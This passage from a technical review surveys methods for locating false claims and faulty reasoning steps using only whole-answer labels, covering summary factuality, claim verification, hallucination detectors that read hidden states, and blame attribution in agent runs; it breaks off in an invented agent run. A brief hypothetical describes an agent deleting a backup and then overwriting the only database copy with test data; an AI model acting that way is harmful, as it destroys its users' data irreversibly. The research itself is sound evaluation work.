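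Bujel and colleagues first pushed the scores of the top few percent of words towards the document's label and all the others towards 0, which raised the word F1 to 14.1 on positive reviews and 19.6 on negative ones. They took the percentage from the share of words that people had marked, so this version needs an estimate of the witness rate. They then had RoBERTa read each sentence separately, without seeing the rest of the document, and combined the results afterwards. This improved localization further, raising the word F1 to 25.5 and 27.3, but lowered the F1 on whole reviews by one to three points.

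They also tested learners' essays from the same exam, this time with one label for each candidate's whole script. The highest word F1 was 24.8, compared with 33.3 with sentence labels, and the model that scored 24.8 had marked most of the words. The longer text explains only part of the drop, because the label now indicated whether the writer was a weaker or stronger candidate, and strong candidates make mistakes too.

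### Factual errors in summaries

The closest test to locating the false claim is in Goyal and Durrett's *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021). They used one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, and people had highlighted every word in the summaries that the article didn't support. They trained on 2,000 summaries and tested on another 500.

Each instance is a grammatical relation between two words. In the summary "Curie married Pierre in 1897", the relations link "married" to "Curie", to "Pierre" and to "1897". A model called DAE (dependency arc entailment) takes the article and the summary as input and estimates, for each relation $a$, the probability $q_a$ that the article supports it. A relation counts as false if either of its words is highlighted.

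DAE-Weak is a version that trains without the highlights. If the summary is clean, every relation in it must be supported. If the summary is flawed, at least one relation must be false, and that relation has to be one that does *not* appear in the article. Let $F$ be the set of relations that must be supported, which in a flawed summary means those that also appear in the article. For a flawed summary, training maximizes

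$$\log \prod_{a \in F} q_a + \log\Big(1 - \prod_{a \notin F} q_a\Big).$$

For a clean summary, $F$ contains every relation and only the first term applies. The second term is noisy-or, restricted to relations the article doesn't contain.

This restriction adds a lot of information. If the article says that Curie married Pierre in 1895, it contains the first two relations in the example but not the link between "married" and "1897". When the summary is labeled "flawed", that link is the only candidate for the error. The restriction thus provides clean labels for parts of flawed summaries, which whole-text labels alone can't do.

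The rule can also mark a false statement as supported. Suppose an article says that Pierre won a prize in 1903 and Marie won one in 1911, and the summary says that Pierre won one in 1911. The article contains both "Pierre won" and "won in 1911", so the rule treats both relations as supported. Mix-ups of this general kind are common. Goyal and Durrett examined 100 summaries by BART, a leading summarizer at the time, and found that 40% of the errors misrepresented information in the article and 60% introduced new information.

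The table compares the two DAE models with a plain classifier that gives one verdict per summary. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on flawed summaries and the accuracy on clean ones, so guessing gives 50.

| Model | Labels used in training | Balanced accuracy on summaries | F1 on relations | F1 on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | Whole summary | 65.6 | – | – |
| DAE-Weak | Whole summary | 70.9 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
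| DAE | Highlighted words | 78.7 | 73.7 | 65.0 |

Breaking the summary into relations seems to have helped detection even without fine-grained labels, although a five-point difference on 500 test summaries isn't decisive. Fine-grained labels helped more, adding eight points to detection, ten to localizing relations and six to localizing words. DAE-Weak found almost as many of the false relations as DAE (77% against 78%), but 45% of the relations it flagged as false were not, compared with 30% for DAE.

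Unsupported words were common in this kind of summary, so a program could get a fairly high F1 by marking every word. DAE later estimated that 32% of the words from an ordinary summarizer trained on these articles were unsupported. If the test summaries were similar, marking every word would give an F1 of about 49. The F1 of 59 from whole-summary labels would then be about 10 points higher than that, and the F1 from highlighted words about 16 points higher.

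Goyal and Durrett also trained DAE on tens of thousands of artificial errors, such as swapped names and numbers, whose exact positions they knew. It was over 90% accurate on held-out errors of the same kinds, but its balanced accuracy on real summaries was only 51 to 53, little better than guessing. Training on two thousand whole-summary verdicts on real errors worked far better than training on perfect locations for artificial ones. But even the best model trained on real errors in the BBC summaries had a balanced accuracy of only 55.9 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where models make different mistakes.

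### Phrase verdicts as hidden variables

*LOREN* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2020) divides single-sentence claims into phrases, 3.3 per claim on average. Each claim is labeled as supported, refuted or left unsettled by Wikipedia. For each phrase, software writes a question that the phrase should answer, and a reading model answers it from the evidence. For the claim "Marie Curie married Pierre Curie in 1897", the question about the date should produce "1895". LOREN then replaces the original phrase with this answer, and a network compares the two versions of the claim.

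The verdict on each phrase is a hidden variable. Nobody labels it, so it has to be inferred from the claim's label during training. A claim is refuted if any phrase is refuted and supported if every phrase is supported. Otherwise, the evidence doesn't settle it. LOREN applies these logical rules to probabilities, which makes its rule for refuted claims a noisy-or.

Training also penalizes phrase verdicts that differ too much from a first guess, called the prior. The prior comes from a separate pretrained model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The prior gives LOREN some information about individual phrases that isn't in the claim labels.

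LOREN gave the right verdict on 81% of claims. When Chen and colleagues combined its phrase verdicts by the logical rules, the result matched its verdict on the whole claim 96% of the time, compared with 54% when they trained it without the logic. They call the explanations faithful because of this agreement. But the agreement doesn't show that the phrase verdicts are correct, because they can match the claim verdict every time even when the model marks the wrong phrase, or every phrase, as false.

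The claim about Curie's wedding has four phrases: her name, "married", his name and the date. If the model gives the date a 0.9 probability of being refuted and the other phrases zero, the claim's probability of being refuted is 0.9. If it gives all four phrases 0.9, the claim's probability is 0.9999. The second set of verdicts is useless for finding the error, yet it fits the label better. The model can also learn it easily, because the network that scores the phrases receives the claim's verdict as an input and can copy it.

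Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they replaced the prior with one that made all verdicts equally likely. Agreement rose slightly, to 97%, and accuracy on claims hardly changed, but the model now gave every phrase in a claim the same verdict. On 100 refuted claims whose false phrases they had marked by hand, its precision was 34% and its F1 was 46.1. With the pretrained prior, precision and recall were both about 76%, and F1 was 74.3. These claims had 1.26 false phrases on average, so marking every phrase false would give a precision of roughly 38% if the claims were of typical length.

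The prior may not need to be very good, as long as it treats the phrases differently. A cruder one, which picked one or two phrases per claim using the model's attention weights, still gave an F1 of 71.4. The evidence for each phrase also mattered. When Chen and colleagues hid all the answers from the reading model, precision fell to 36% but accuracy on whole claims barely changed, so the failure in localization would not have been visible from the claim verdicts alone.

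Annotators could mark only phrases that the software had extracted, which made the test somewhat easier. A false phrase that the software missed couldn't count against LOREN.

### Masking the rest of the sentence

Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022) made copying much harder in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*. Their task, natural language inference (NLI), is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Their system, SLR-NLI, splits the second sentence into spans at its noun phrases. In their example, the first sentence describes a man in a wetsuit walking out of the water, and the second adds that he is carrying a surfboard, so only the span about the surfboard is unsupported.

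To score a span, a BERT transformer receives the full first sentence but only that span of the second, with the rest masked. This prevents context mixing between spans, so the surfboard can't raise the score of "a man". One layer scores each span for contradictions and another for unsupported additions, and training pulls the highest span score towards the sentence's label. At test time, rules like LOREN's combine the span verdicts into a verdict on the sentence.

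The masking barely reduced detection accuracy, which was 90.3% on whole sentences, against 90.8% for an ordinary BERT classifier. Because some spans make no sense alone, SLR-NLI also scores longer spans made of neighbouring ones, but it came to rely on these too much. With only whole-sentence labels, span accuracy was 84.75%, and it rose to 87.91% when Stacey and colleagues removed all the longer spans from a random 10% of training examples. That was almost as high as the 88.29% they got by training on human explanations that highlighted the important words.

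However, the measure only covers spans that contain all of the words a person had highlighted, and it counts a span as correct if its verdict matches the sentence's label. It doesn't test whether the model also wrongly flagged another span in a flawed sentence. A program that copied the ordinary classifier's verdict onto every span would have a span accuracy of about 91%. The model's design is better evidence of localization, because a model that processes one span at a time can't easily copy a verdict on the whole sentence.

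Masking fails when the error is in how the parts fit together. The HANS test set pairs sentences such as "the doctor was paid by the actor" and "the doctor paid the actor". The second uses only words from the first, and the mistake is in who paid whom. SLR-NLI's accuracy on HANS was 50.6% after training on 1,000 examples from one data set and 50.0% after training on 1,000 from another, about the same as guessing. But ordinary BERT scored only 53.2% and 50.3%, so masking probably wasn't the main problem. On a broader collection of unfamiliar texts, SLR-NLI with human explanations outscored BERT by six to eight points.

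Stacey and colleagues doubt that the method would work on longer texts without changes. In a long answer, masking would also hide the context that many claims need.

### Misinforming sentences in the news

*WSDMS* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used much longer texts, news articles of 27 to 30 sentences on average. Each article had one label, true or fake, and the task was to find the sentences containing misinformation. Because the article alone rarely shows which sentence is false, the model also uses Twitter conversations about it. It links each conversation to similar sentences in the article, so a reply that disputes a sum of money can count as evidence against the sentence that mentions the sum. Each article had between 9 and 16 conversations, with up to 340 posts in each on average.

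Yang and colleagues considered the standard assumption too strict because one wrongly flagged sentence would make a true article look fake. They instead used an attention-weighted average of the sentence scores. This average tolerates false alarms, but enough harmless sentences can outweigh a false one, as in Raff and Holt's tests.

On three data sets, F1 was between 0.85 and 0.94 for whole articles and between 0.60 and 0.66 for sentences. Accuracy on sentences was 64% to 66%. Two-thirds of the test articles were true. If every sentence in those articles was also true, a program that never flagged anything would have been right about at least two-thirds of the sentences.

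When all the models trained on the same few articles, the best ones with sentence labels had an F1 of 0.57 to 0.58, while WSDMS, which used only article labels, had 0.52 to 0.53. WSDMS then trained on the original training sets and beat them all. For political news, the original set had 1,056 labelled articles, roughly seven times the 147 or so with labelled sentences. For celebrity news, it had about 130 times as many. This shows that a large number of article labels can produce better results than a small number of sentence labels, but it doesn't establish how many article labels are worth one sentence label, because the competing models had different designs.

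Yang and colleagues also asked six people to judge 120 articles. They were right 98.9% of the time and took 3 seconds per article when the suspect sentences and linked conversations were marked, compared with 79.5% and 10 seconds when they saw only the articles and posts. But the marked sentences probably revealed the model's verdict on the article, and 3 seconds isn't long enough to check whether the marks are right.

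The model can't handle articles in which several true sentences together give a false impression. Yang and colleagues noticed no such articles in their data, but they suspect they are fairly common in real-world fake news.

### Correct verdicts with misplaced blame

Some detectors need no training on whole-text labels because they check each part of a text against a source. They can still classify the whole text correctly while flagging the wrong part. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tested two detectors that were popular for summaries. For each name or noun phrase in a summary, these detectors generate a question that the phrase should answer. They then answer the question from the article and compare that answer with the phrase. The summary's score is the average match.

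On one of three data sets, both detectors were better than the simpler methods at telling flawed summaries from clean ones. But on all three, they were worse at locating the errors than a trivial rule that marks as an error any content word that doesn't appear in the article. This rule resembles the restriction built into DAE-Weak. Goyal and Durrett compared DAE-Weak's localization only with DAE's, so it is unclear how much of DAE-Weak's success came from the labels and how much from the restriction.

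The detectors failed because of how they worded their questions. In one example, a summary states that someone has collected matchbox labels for the past 15 years, but the article mentions only the labels. To check "matchbox labels", the detector generates the question of what the person has been collecting for 15 years. The article doesn't contain an answer, so the detector marks the labels as false, although they are correct. This is context mixing again, but here the false detail enters the text of the question about the true one instead of its hidden states.

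On one set of flawed summaries, 93% of one detector's questions contained a detail that was not in the article. On the same set, the other detector judged 56% of the correct phrases to be correct when the question contained no error, but only 31% when the question contained a detail from outside the article. Misjudging a correct phrase for this reason does not harm detection, because it can only happen in summaries that are already flawed.

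Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths. At any fixed length, these questions located errors no better than the automatic ones did. Long questions repeated more of the summary's errors, and short ones were often ambiguous. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary but several in the article.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MedHal-Loc*, found the same separation between detecting errors and locating them in newer tests on medical text. They planted one error in each of 300 short statements and checked whether the part that a detector ranked as most suspicious overlapped with it. A system that breaks text into subject–relation–object triples was the second best of five at detection, but its top-ranked triple overlapped with the error only 39% of the time, compared with 36% for a random triple. In 41% of the statements, none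 of the triples it extracted contained the error. A much simpler method checks each clause separately against the evidence. Its top-ranked clause overlapped with the error 62% of the time, compared with 42% for a random clause.

### How short the texts were

The table lists the experiments that trained on whole-text labels. F1 and accuracy are out of 100. The tasks and measures differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

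| Study | Text with one label | Detection | Localization from whole-text labels | Localization with finer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rei and Søgaard, hedges | One sentence | F1 85 | Word F1 73 | 79 |
| Rei and Søgaard, grammar | One sentence | F1 85 | Word F1 28 | 35 |
| Goyal and Durrett | One-sentence summary | Balanced accuracy 71 | Word F1 59 | 65 |
| Chen and colleagues (LOREN) | One-sentence claim | Accuracy 81 | Phrase F1 74 | – |
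| Stacey and colleagues | One sentence | Accuracy 90 | Span accuracy 85–88 | 88 |
| Yang and colleagues | Article of 27–30 sentences | F1 85–94 | Sentence F1 60–66 | 57–58, from far fewer articles |
| Bujel and colleagues (2023) | Film review | F1 91–94 | Word F1 7–27 | – |

Detection was as good on the long texts as on the short ones, but localization was mostly worse. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies. At that rate, a one-sentence summary makes about four claims and one of these news articles makes about 120 to 130. Everyday chatbot responses are closer to the summaries, since OpenAI counted roughly nine claims in each. A long research answer is more like the news articles, but the experiments on those articles also used thousands of Twitter posts.

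Localization looks easy in short texts because they have few parts to choose from. In the medical statements, a sentence picked at random contained the planted error 69% of the time. In a 200-claim answer with four false claims, a claim picked at random is false 2% of the time.

A good scorer also becomes much less useful as the text grows. Suppose a scorer has a 95% chance of ranking the one false claim in an answer above any given true claim, independently for each true claim. The false claim then comes first 86% of the time among four claims, but only 8% of the time among 50. Among 200 claims, about ten true ones rank above it on average, and a reviewer would have to check those first. That is still much less work than checking all 200, but the scorer no longer pinpoints the error.

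*DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a benchmark of long image captions, notes that existing data sets with token-level marks are largely limited to short descriptions. Bujel and colleagues (2023) made a similar complaint about long documents.

### Marks written by language models

None of these experiments with whole-text labels used a current language model. Some newer work still uses multiple-instance learning for localization. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025), for example, uses it to look for security flaws in code. But a language model can now also write the missing error marks.

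Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, worked on the same inference task as SLR-NLI. They gave a language model both sentences and the correct verdict, and asked it to mark the words that justified the verdict. It only had to locate the evidence, not judge whether anything was wrong. Its marks had an IoU of 0.69 with marks made by hand. They then trained a smaller model on the machine-written marks and published about a million machine-marked examples.

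The same approach could work for long answers. The prompt would include a reviewer's note that the answer contains an error, and the language model would propose where the error is. Here the whole-answer label helps locate the error in one answer, whereas MIL trains on such labels to locate errors in all of them. The two methods could be combined by using the proposed locations as the kind of prior that LOREN needed.

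Machine-written marks have to be checked against human ones. Besides the planted errors, the medical benchmark included 40 errors that a language model had made naturally. Three language models marked where each error was, and their marks agreed closely, with an average pairwise F1 of 0.87. A human expert then checked 18 of the marks and fully accepted only one, so close agreement did not guarantee accuracy, as with LOREN's phrase verdicts. Most of these errors reversed the source's conclusion, which made the whole statement wrong rather than a particular phrase.

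*ToolHACE* (2026), a benchmark of answers that language models wrote using tools, would suit a repeat of Goyal and Durrett's comparison. It derives its whole-answer labels from marked spans by the standard assumption. It scores detection and localization separately, and counts a predicted span only if its IoU with a marked span exceeds 0.75. An experimenter could train one detector on the derived whole-answer labels, a second on locations proposed by a language model and a third on the benchmark's marked spans, then compare all three on the same held-out answers.

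## Detectors that read a language model's hidden states

A detector can read the hidden states of the language model that wrote the answer, rather than the finished text that the models in those text experiments read. These states may contain traces of uncertainty that the wording doesn't reveal. Two such detectors learn from response-level labels. HaMI, by Niu and colleagues, scores every token, while Fujikawa and Sato's detector scores only the whole answer. Both groups report how well their detectors separate flawed answers from correct ones, but neither measures how often a detector locates the error.

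### How HaMI scores tokens

HaMI takes each token's hidden state from one layer of the language model, usually near the middle. A small network turns each state into a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. The answer's score $S$ is the average of its $k$ highest token scores, where $k$ depends on the answer's length $\ell$ in tokens:

$$k = \lfloor 0.1\,\ell \rfloor + 1.$$

So $k$ is 2 for a ten-token answer and 75 for a 740-token one. Training compares a flawed answer, with score $S^+$, to a correct one, with score $S^-$, and minimizes

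$$L = 1 - S^+ + S^-.$$

If the two highest token scores are 0.8 and 0.6 in the flawed answer and 0.4 and 0.2 in the correct one, the answer scores are 0.7 and 0.3 and the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches 0 when the top tokens all score 1 in the flawed answer and 0 in the correct one.

With this loss, the push on each selected token in a flawed answer is $p_i(1-p_i)/k$, which is tiny when the score is near 0. If the top two tokens both score 0.05, each gets a push of 0.024, compared with 0.475 under the log loss used in the earlier examples. HaMI therefore learns slowly from flawed answers that it currently misses, but for the same reason a correct answer mislabeled as flawed probably does less damage.

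A second term in the loss, $(p_i - p_{i-1})^2$, penalizes differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens. Niu and colleagues added it because each token depends on the ones before it, so scores near a peak should be similar. The term also blurs the location of an error. If the penalties are summed over the answer, a single token with a score of 1 among zeros has a total penalty of 2, while a peak that rises evenly over five tokens and falls evenly over the next five has a total penalty of 0.4. The blurring matters little to a reviewer who needs to find the right sentence, but it matters more when one sentence contains several claims, like the one about the Curies' wedding and discovery.

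The full version of HaMI also asks the language model the same question several times and multiplies every hidden state in an answer by $1 + P$, where $P$ is the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. If five of six samples agree, $P$ is 0.83 and HaMI multiplies each state by 1.83. Fujikawa and Sato found that this scaling tends to lower scores, and lowers them more for correct answers, partly because correct answers agree with each other more often.

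Agreement can't help with localization directly, because the multiplier is the same for every token in the answer. Niu and colleagues also tried multiplying by the probability the language model gave each token, which varies between tokens. This changed AUROC by 0.002 or less in three of four comparisons and raised it by 0.012 in the fourth.

### The maximum of each feature

Fujikawa and Sato wanted to match the full version of HaMI without the extra samples. Their feature-pooling method, described earlier, uses 256 features of each hidden state $h_i$:

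$$v_j = \max_i\, \max(0,\, W_j^\top h_i), \qquad z = \sum_{j=1}^{256} w_j v_j.$$

The evidence in the logit $z$ can come from as many as 256 different tokens, so the detector gives no verdict on any single token. Tracing each term $w_j v_j$ back to its token would rule out at least 484 tokens of a 740-token answer. But as in the earlier two-feature example, this would only show which tokens influenced the verdict, not which are wrong.

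The features also don't seem to be specific to errors. Fujikawa and Sato examined their trained detectors on long answers and found that a typical feature was active on about half of the tokens. A feature that responded only to invented dates or names would be active on far fewer. A feature's highest value might still fall on an error, but nobody has checked.

The detector updates 256 running maxima as the language model writes, so it doesn't need to store any hidden states. Its median overhead on short answers was 0.5% of the response time. The full version of HaMI took 7 to 34 times as long as the single-pass detectors. On long answers by a 70-billion-parameter model, the average time rose from 96 seconds to 497. Nearly all of the extra time was spent generating four more answers and comparing their meanings. HaMI without the agreement weighting also added about 1% or less, so scoring every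 token takes almost no extra time.

### Results on one-sentence answers

Both groups tested their detectors on the same four sets of questions, covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, Google searches and biomedicine. They used three language models, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. Another language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The table averages AUROC over the twelve combinations of model and question set. The two groups used different data splits and labelling models, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

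| Detector | Niu and colleagues | Fujikawa and Sato |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (reads the last token only) | 0.803 | 0.856 |
| HaMI without agreement weighting | 0.826 | 0.858 |
| HaMI with agreement weighting | 0.851 | 0.885 |
| Mean of each feature | – | 0.870 |
| Maximum of each feature | – | 0.888 |

Niu and colleagues found that choosing tokens adaptively added 0.023 to AUROC. When Fujikawa and Sato repeated the comparison, the gain was only 0.002. Agreement weighting helped by a similar amount in both studies.

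Niu and colleagues also compared token selection with reading one fixed token in an otherwise similar detector. On TriviaQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the last token gave an AUROC of 0.890, against 0.897 for HaMI. These answers averaged about ten tokens, and the last token's state can contain information about all of them because each token's state draws on the tokens before it. Niu and colleagues argue that selection becomes more valuable as answers get longer, but its advantage over the last token showed no clear trend in their four comparisons. It was 0.007 at 10 tokens, 0.030 at 13.5, 0.012 at 15 and 0.022 at 17.5.

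Much of the signal may not be located in any particular word. Semantic entropy, which uses only the agreement among sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.828 on the same TriviaQA answers. It measures whether the model answers the question consistently and does not show where in the answer an error lies.

The HaMI paper's evidence for localization is an illustration that highlights the two highest-scoring tokens in each of two answers, one flawed and one correct. The scores are much higher in the flawed answer. Niu and colleagues observe that the selected tokens are at or near the words that answer the question. If the question is when the Curies married, those words are the year, which is also the error if the answer is wrong. So a detector would produce the same picture if it had learned only to find the words that answer the question and to judge whether the model could answer it correctly.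 In the ten-claim biography, every claim supplies information the user asked for, so finding the words that answer the question wouldn't narrow the search for the false claim.

The 10% rule is also hard to evaluate on short answers. AUROC stayed stable when Niu and colleagues varied the share of selected tokens from 0 to 20%, but in a ten-token answer this only changes $k$ from one to three. Longer answers would be a stricter test. *BALTO* (2026) reports that a median of 1.87% of tokens per response were hallucinated in a set of answers to financial questions. At that rate, a 740-token answer has about 14 wrong tokens. HaMI would average the top 75, so even with a perfect ranking, about 61 of the tokens whose scores it raised would be correct.

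### Results on long answers

Fujikawa and Sato also ran both kinds of detector on LongFact++, Obeso and colleagues' collection of long answers. Its prompts ask for as many specific details as possible about a topic, a famous person, a set of citations or a landmark court case. The median answer has about 740 tokens. Fujikawa and Sato trained each detector on 1,000 answers, half of them flawed, and tested it on 1,500. The table shows AUROC for whole answers by the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA models.

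| Detector | Score for every token? | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-token probe | No | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| HaMI | Yes | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| Mean of each feature | No | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of each feature | No | 0.783 | 0.739 |
| Log-sum-exp of token scores | Yes | 0.784 | 0.752 |

Reading one fixed token worked much worse here than on short answers. Agreement weighting no longer helped HaMI (0.711 on the 8B model and 0.663 on the 70B). One likely reason is that two long, detailed answers rarely have the same meaning as a whole, even when most of their claims agree.

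The last row is the most encouraging for localization. Log-sum-exp pooling is a smooth version of the maximum, and this detector learns during training how closely to approximate the maximum. It pools token *scores*, as HaMI does, and it did slightly better than taking the maximum of each feature on both models. Good detection on long answers therefore doesn't require giving up token scores. HaMI's lower results must have another cause, perhaps its loss function or its rule of averaging the top 10%.

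The tie between the mean and the maximum on the 70B model is less encouraging, because it suggests that much of the useful signal was spread across the answer, as it would be if the detector had learned to recognize obscure subjects. Averaging over 740 tokens should have diluted evidence that was only in a few wrong names and dates. Fujikawa and Sato did rule out answer length as the main explanation, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.586 on the 8B model and 0.517 on the 70B. The type of prompt could matter more. If the models invent citations more often than facts about famous people, a detector could raise its score a lot by recognizing requests for citations.

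### The 10% labelling threshold

In this experiment, a "clean" answer could contain a false claim. LongFact++ has a verdict on each name, date or other entity that its annotation software checked. Fujikawa and Sato labeled a whole answer flawed only if at least 10% of its checked entities were unsupported. The median answer had 13 checked entities for the 8B model and 14 for the 70B. One unsupported entity out of 13 is 7.7%, so a typical answer with a single error was labeled clean.

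A rough calculation suggests that this happened often. If every answer had the median number of entities and errors occurred independently, about 17% of the 8B model's entities and 11% of the 70B's would have to be unsupported to match the observed shares of flawed answers (67% and 45%). In that case, 73% of the 8B model's "clean" answers and 62% of the 70B's would contain one unsupported entity. Real errors cluster, so the true shares are probably lower, but they are unlikely to be small.

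This threshold breaks the standard assumption in the way that most harms localization. If HaMI correctly gives its highest scores to the one wrong date in an answer labelled clean, its loss pushes those scores down. The detector does best under these labels if it learns to recognize answers with *several* errors. A general sign of difficulty may predict such answers better than any single wrong detail does. The threshold might still be sensible for a reader who wants to avoid unreliable answers, and it doesn't invalidate the AUROCs.

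Fujikawa and Sato are clear that their results are about detection. They list localizing errors at the token level as future work.

### Probes trained on entity labels

Obeso and colleagues trained detectors to find the wrong part of a long answer, using labels on the parts rather than the whole answer. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each entity in an answer as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information to decide. They counted the last two as hallucinated.

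These labels contain errors. A person who checked the labels of 50 entities agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. The annotation software found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The simplest detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in each token's hidden state. Its training starts with a loss on every token's label and gradually shifts to a loss on the highest token score in each entity. The second loss is multiple-instance learning again, but each bag is an entity of just a few tokens, so it doesn't matter to a reader if the probe picks the wrong token within it.

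On long answers to factual prompts, the linear probe's AUROC for entities was 0.854 with the 8B model and 0.867 with the 70B model. Another version, which also trains small additions to the language model's weights, reached 0.894 and 0.905. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported entities, this version found 68% and 72% of the hallucinated ones. In an answer with 14 entities, two of them wrong, it would on average catch 1.4 of the wrong entities and flag 1.2 of the correct ones.

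One of their experiments comes close to testing localization from response-level labels. They trained probes on short trivia answers, labelling only the entity that answered the question. Such a label is almost a label for the whole answer, because the answer makes only one claim. When they tested these probes on entities in long answers, AUROC was about 0.10 lower than for probes trained on long answers, however many short answers they used, which would put it at roughly 0.75. Perplexity, which here measures how low a probability the language model assigned to its own words, needs no training and had an AUROC of 0.760 on long answers by the same model. Short answers are a convenient source of labels, but a probe trained on them may detect little in long answers that the model's own word probabilities don't already show.

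### Testing token scores against entity labels

The LongFact++ labels would make it fairly easy to find out whether HaMI or a similar detector can locate errors. Nobody appears to have published such a test on long factual answers. It could work as follows:

1. Turn the entity labels of the training answers into one label per answer, and hide the entity labels from the detector. Count an answer as flawed if it has any unsupported entity, and leave out answers with undecided ones.
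2. Train HaMI, log-sum-exp pooling and other detectors that keep token scores on these answer labels.
3. Give each entity in the test answers the highest score among its tokens, as Obeso and colleagues do.
4. In each flawed answer, measure how often an unsupported entity scores higher than a supported one, and how often the top-scoring entity is unsupported.

The strict rule in step 1 should still leave enough clean answers. LongFact++ has about 9,700 answers from each of the two LLaMA models. On the rough assumptions above, about 870 of the 8B model's answers and 2,000 of the 70B model's would have no unsupported entities, before removing answers with undecided entities. Fujikawa and Sato used only 500 clean answers for training. Repeating the test with their 10% threshold would show how much worse localization gets when answers labeled clean contain errors.

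Step 4 compares entities within the same answer because, as with tissue slides, differences between whole answers can inflate an AUROC pooled over all entities. On the same rough assumptions for the 70B model, a program that gave every entity its answer's correct label under the 10% rule would have an AUROC of about 0.68, or higher if errors cluster. Obeso and colleagues also seem to pool entities from different answers, so the experimenter should recompute their AUROCs within answers before using them as a benchmark.

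The test should include perplexity as a baseline that needs no labels and the entity-trained probe as a rough upper limit. If the answer-trained detector did no better than perplexity, its labels would have added nothing useful for localization. If it did nearly as well as the entity-trained probe, developers could skip most of the expensive web searches. Noise in the entity labels would lower every detector's score, so comparing the detectors would be more informative than any single score.

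The experimenter should also record where the highest-scoring token falls and how far it is from the nearest unsupported entity. Context mixing and HaMI's smoothness term could both move the highest score to a comma or a word just after the false entity. Step 3 would count that as a miss, though a reviewer would probably find it helpful. The distance would distinguish this case from a peak on the last token of the answer, which wouldn't help a reviewer.

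The detectors in *CORTEX* (2026) and *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) train on token labels, so they don't show whether a detector can learn to locate a false claim from whole-answer labels alone. Reading hidden states also doesn't make localization easy. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), the best F1 for marking hallucinated spans was 0.35, even though every version had an accuracy of 95% or 96%.

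### A test on mathematical reasoning

The closest published test uses mathematical reasoning instead of factual answers. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong solutions by two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters). They split each solution into steps, restarted the model from many of these steps and recorded how often it still reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first one from which the success rate stayed at or below 10%.

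A probe trained only on whether the final answer was right detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used text features, such as how often the model checked its work, had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. To test whether a probe could also locate the failing step, Subhnil and colleagues used a similar probe on the smaller model. It estimated the chance of success after each step, and they picked the step where the estimate fell most. They compared this method with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution, which is a strong baseline because failing steps typically come about 70% of the way through. The probe did worse than the rule in all five training runs.

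This looks like detection without localization, but the response-level labels may not be the cause. Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe directly on the failing steps, and on the smaller model it did not beat the fixed-fraction rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several of these probes beat the rule in one of two set-ups, so the hidden states probably contain some information about where the failing step is. The researchers suspect that their reference locations were too noisy to reveal it, since they estimated each success rate from only 4 to 16 restarts and tested only every second step. In about half of the solutions, the hidden state used for the final step also mistakenly came from an earlier one.

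A failing step is also different from a false claim. An arithmetic mistake is not a failing step if the model corrects it two steps later and still reaches the right answer. A step that contains only true statements can be a failing step, because it can commit the model to an approach that rarely leads to the right answer.

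## Blaming steps in reasoning chains and agent runs

An answer key or a test program can easily produce thousands of outcome labels for reasoning chains and agent runs. But these labels record only whether the result was right, and the standard assumption holds only if a label records whether every step was right.

### Repaired, cascading and joint errors

A run can succeed with a wrong step in it. The agent may fix its mistake, as when it mistypes a file name, reads the error message and tries again. An unfixed mistake can also leave the result right, as when two arithmetic slips cancel out. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites evidence that many passing runs succeed through brittle trial and error. In all these runs the outcome label counts wrong steps as correct, which makes the clean labels that MIL depends on most less reliable.

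A mistake that agents often repair, like an error that reviewers often overlook, can look safer than a harmless step that appears mainly in hard tasks. Task difficulty has also distorted the link between run length and failure. *Failure as a Process* cites a comparison of 9,374 runs in which this widely reported link reversed once the researchers controlled for difficulty.

One error can also cause another, as when the Curies' false wedding date led to a false conclusion about how long they had been married. Jia and colleagues handle this by labelling partial chains instead of single steps. A partial chain is positive if it contains an error, and so is every longer version of it. The first positive partial chain therefore ends at the first error, and nobody has to decide whether later steps contain errors of their own. The basic scheme assumes, however, that the model never corrects itself.

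Some failures result from two steps that would each have been harmless alone. For example, an agent might delete an old backup to free up space, then later overwrite the database, now the only copy, with test data. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that failures in complex tasks often come from several compounding errors, and it defines the target as a *set* of steps.

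A common test for blaming a step is to imagine it done correctly. *DeFA* (2026), which uses a language model to investigate failed runs, checks whether a correct action was feasible at that point and whether it would have turned the failure into a success. In the database example, both steps pass this test, so it doesn't single out either one. If a run contains two unrelated fatal mistakes, neither passes, because correcting one still leaves the other.

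### One early error in an agent run

In this invented run, an agent has to work out how many years passed between Marie Curie's wedding (1895) and her first Nobel Prize (1903). The right answer is eight.

| Step | What the agent does | Status | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens a biography of Marie Curie | Correct | 0.05 |
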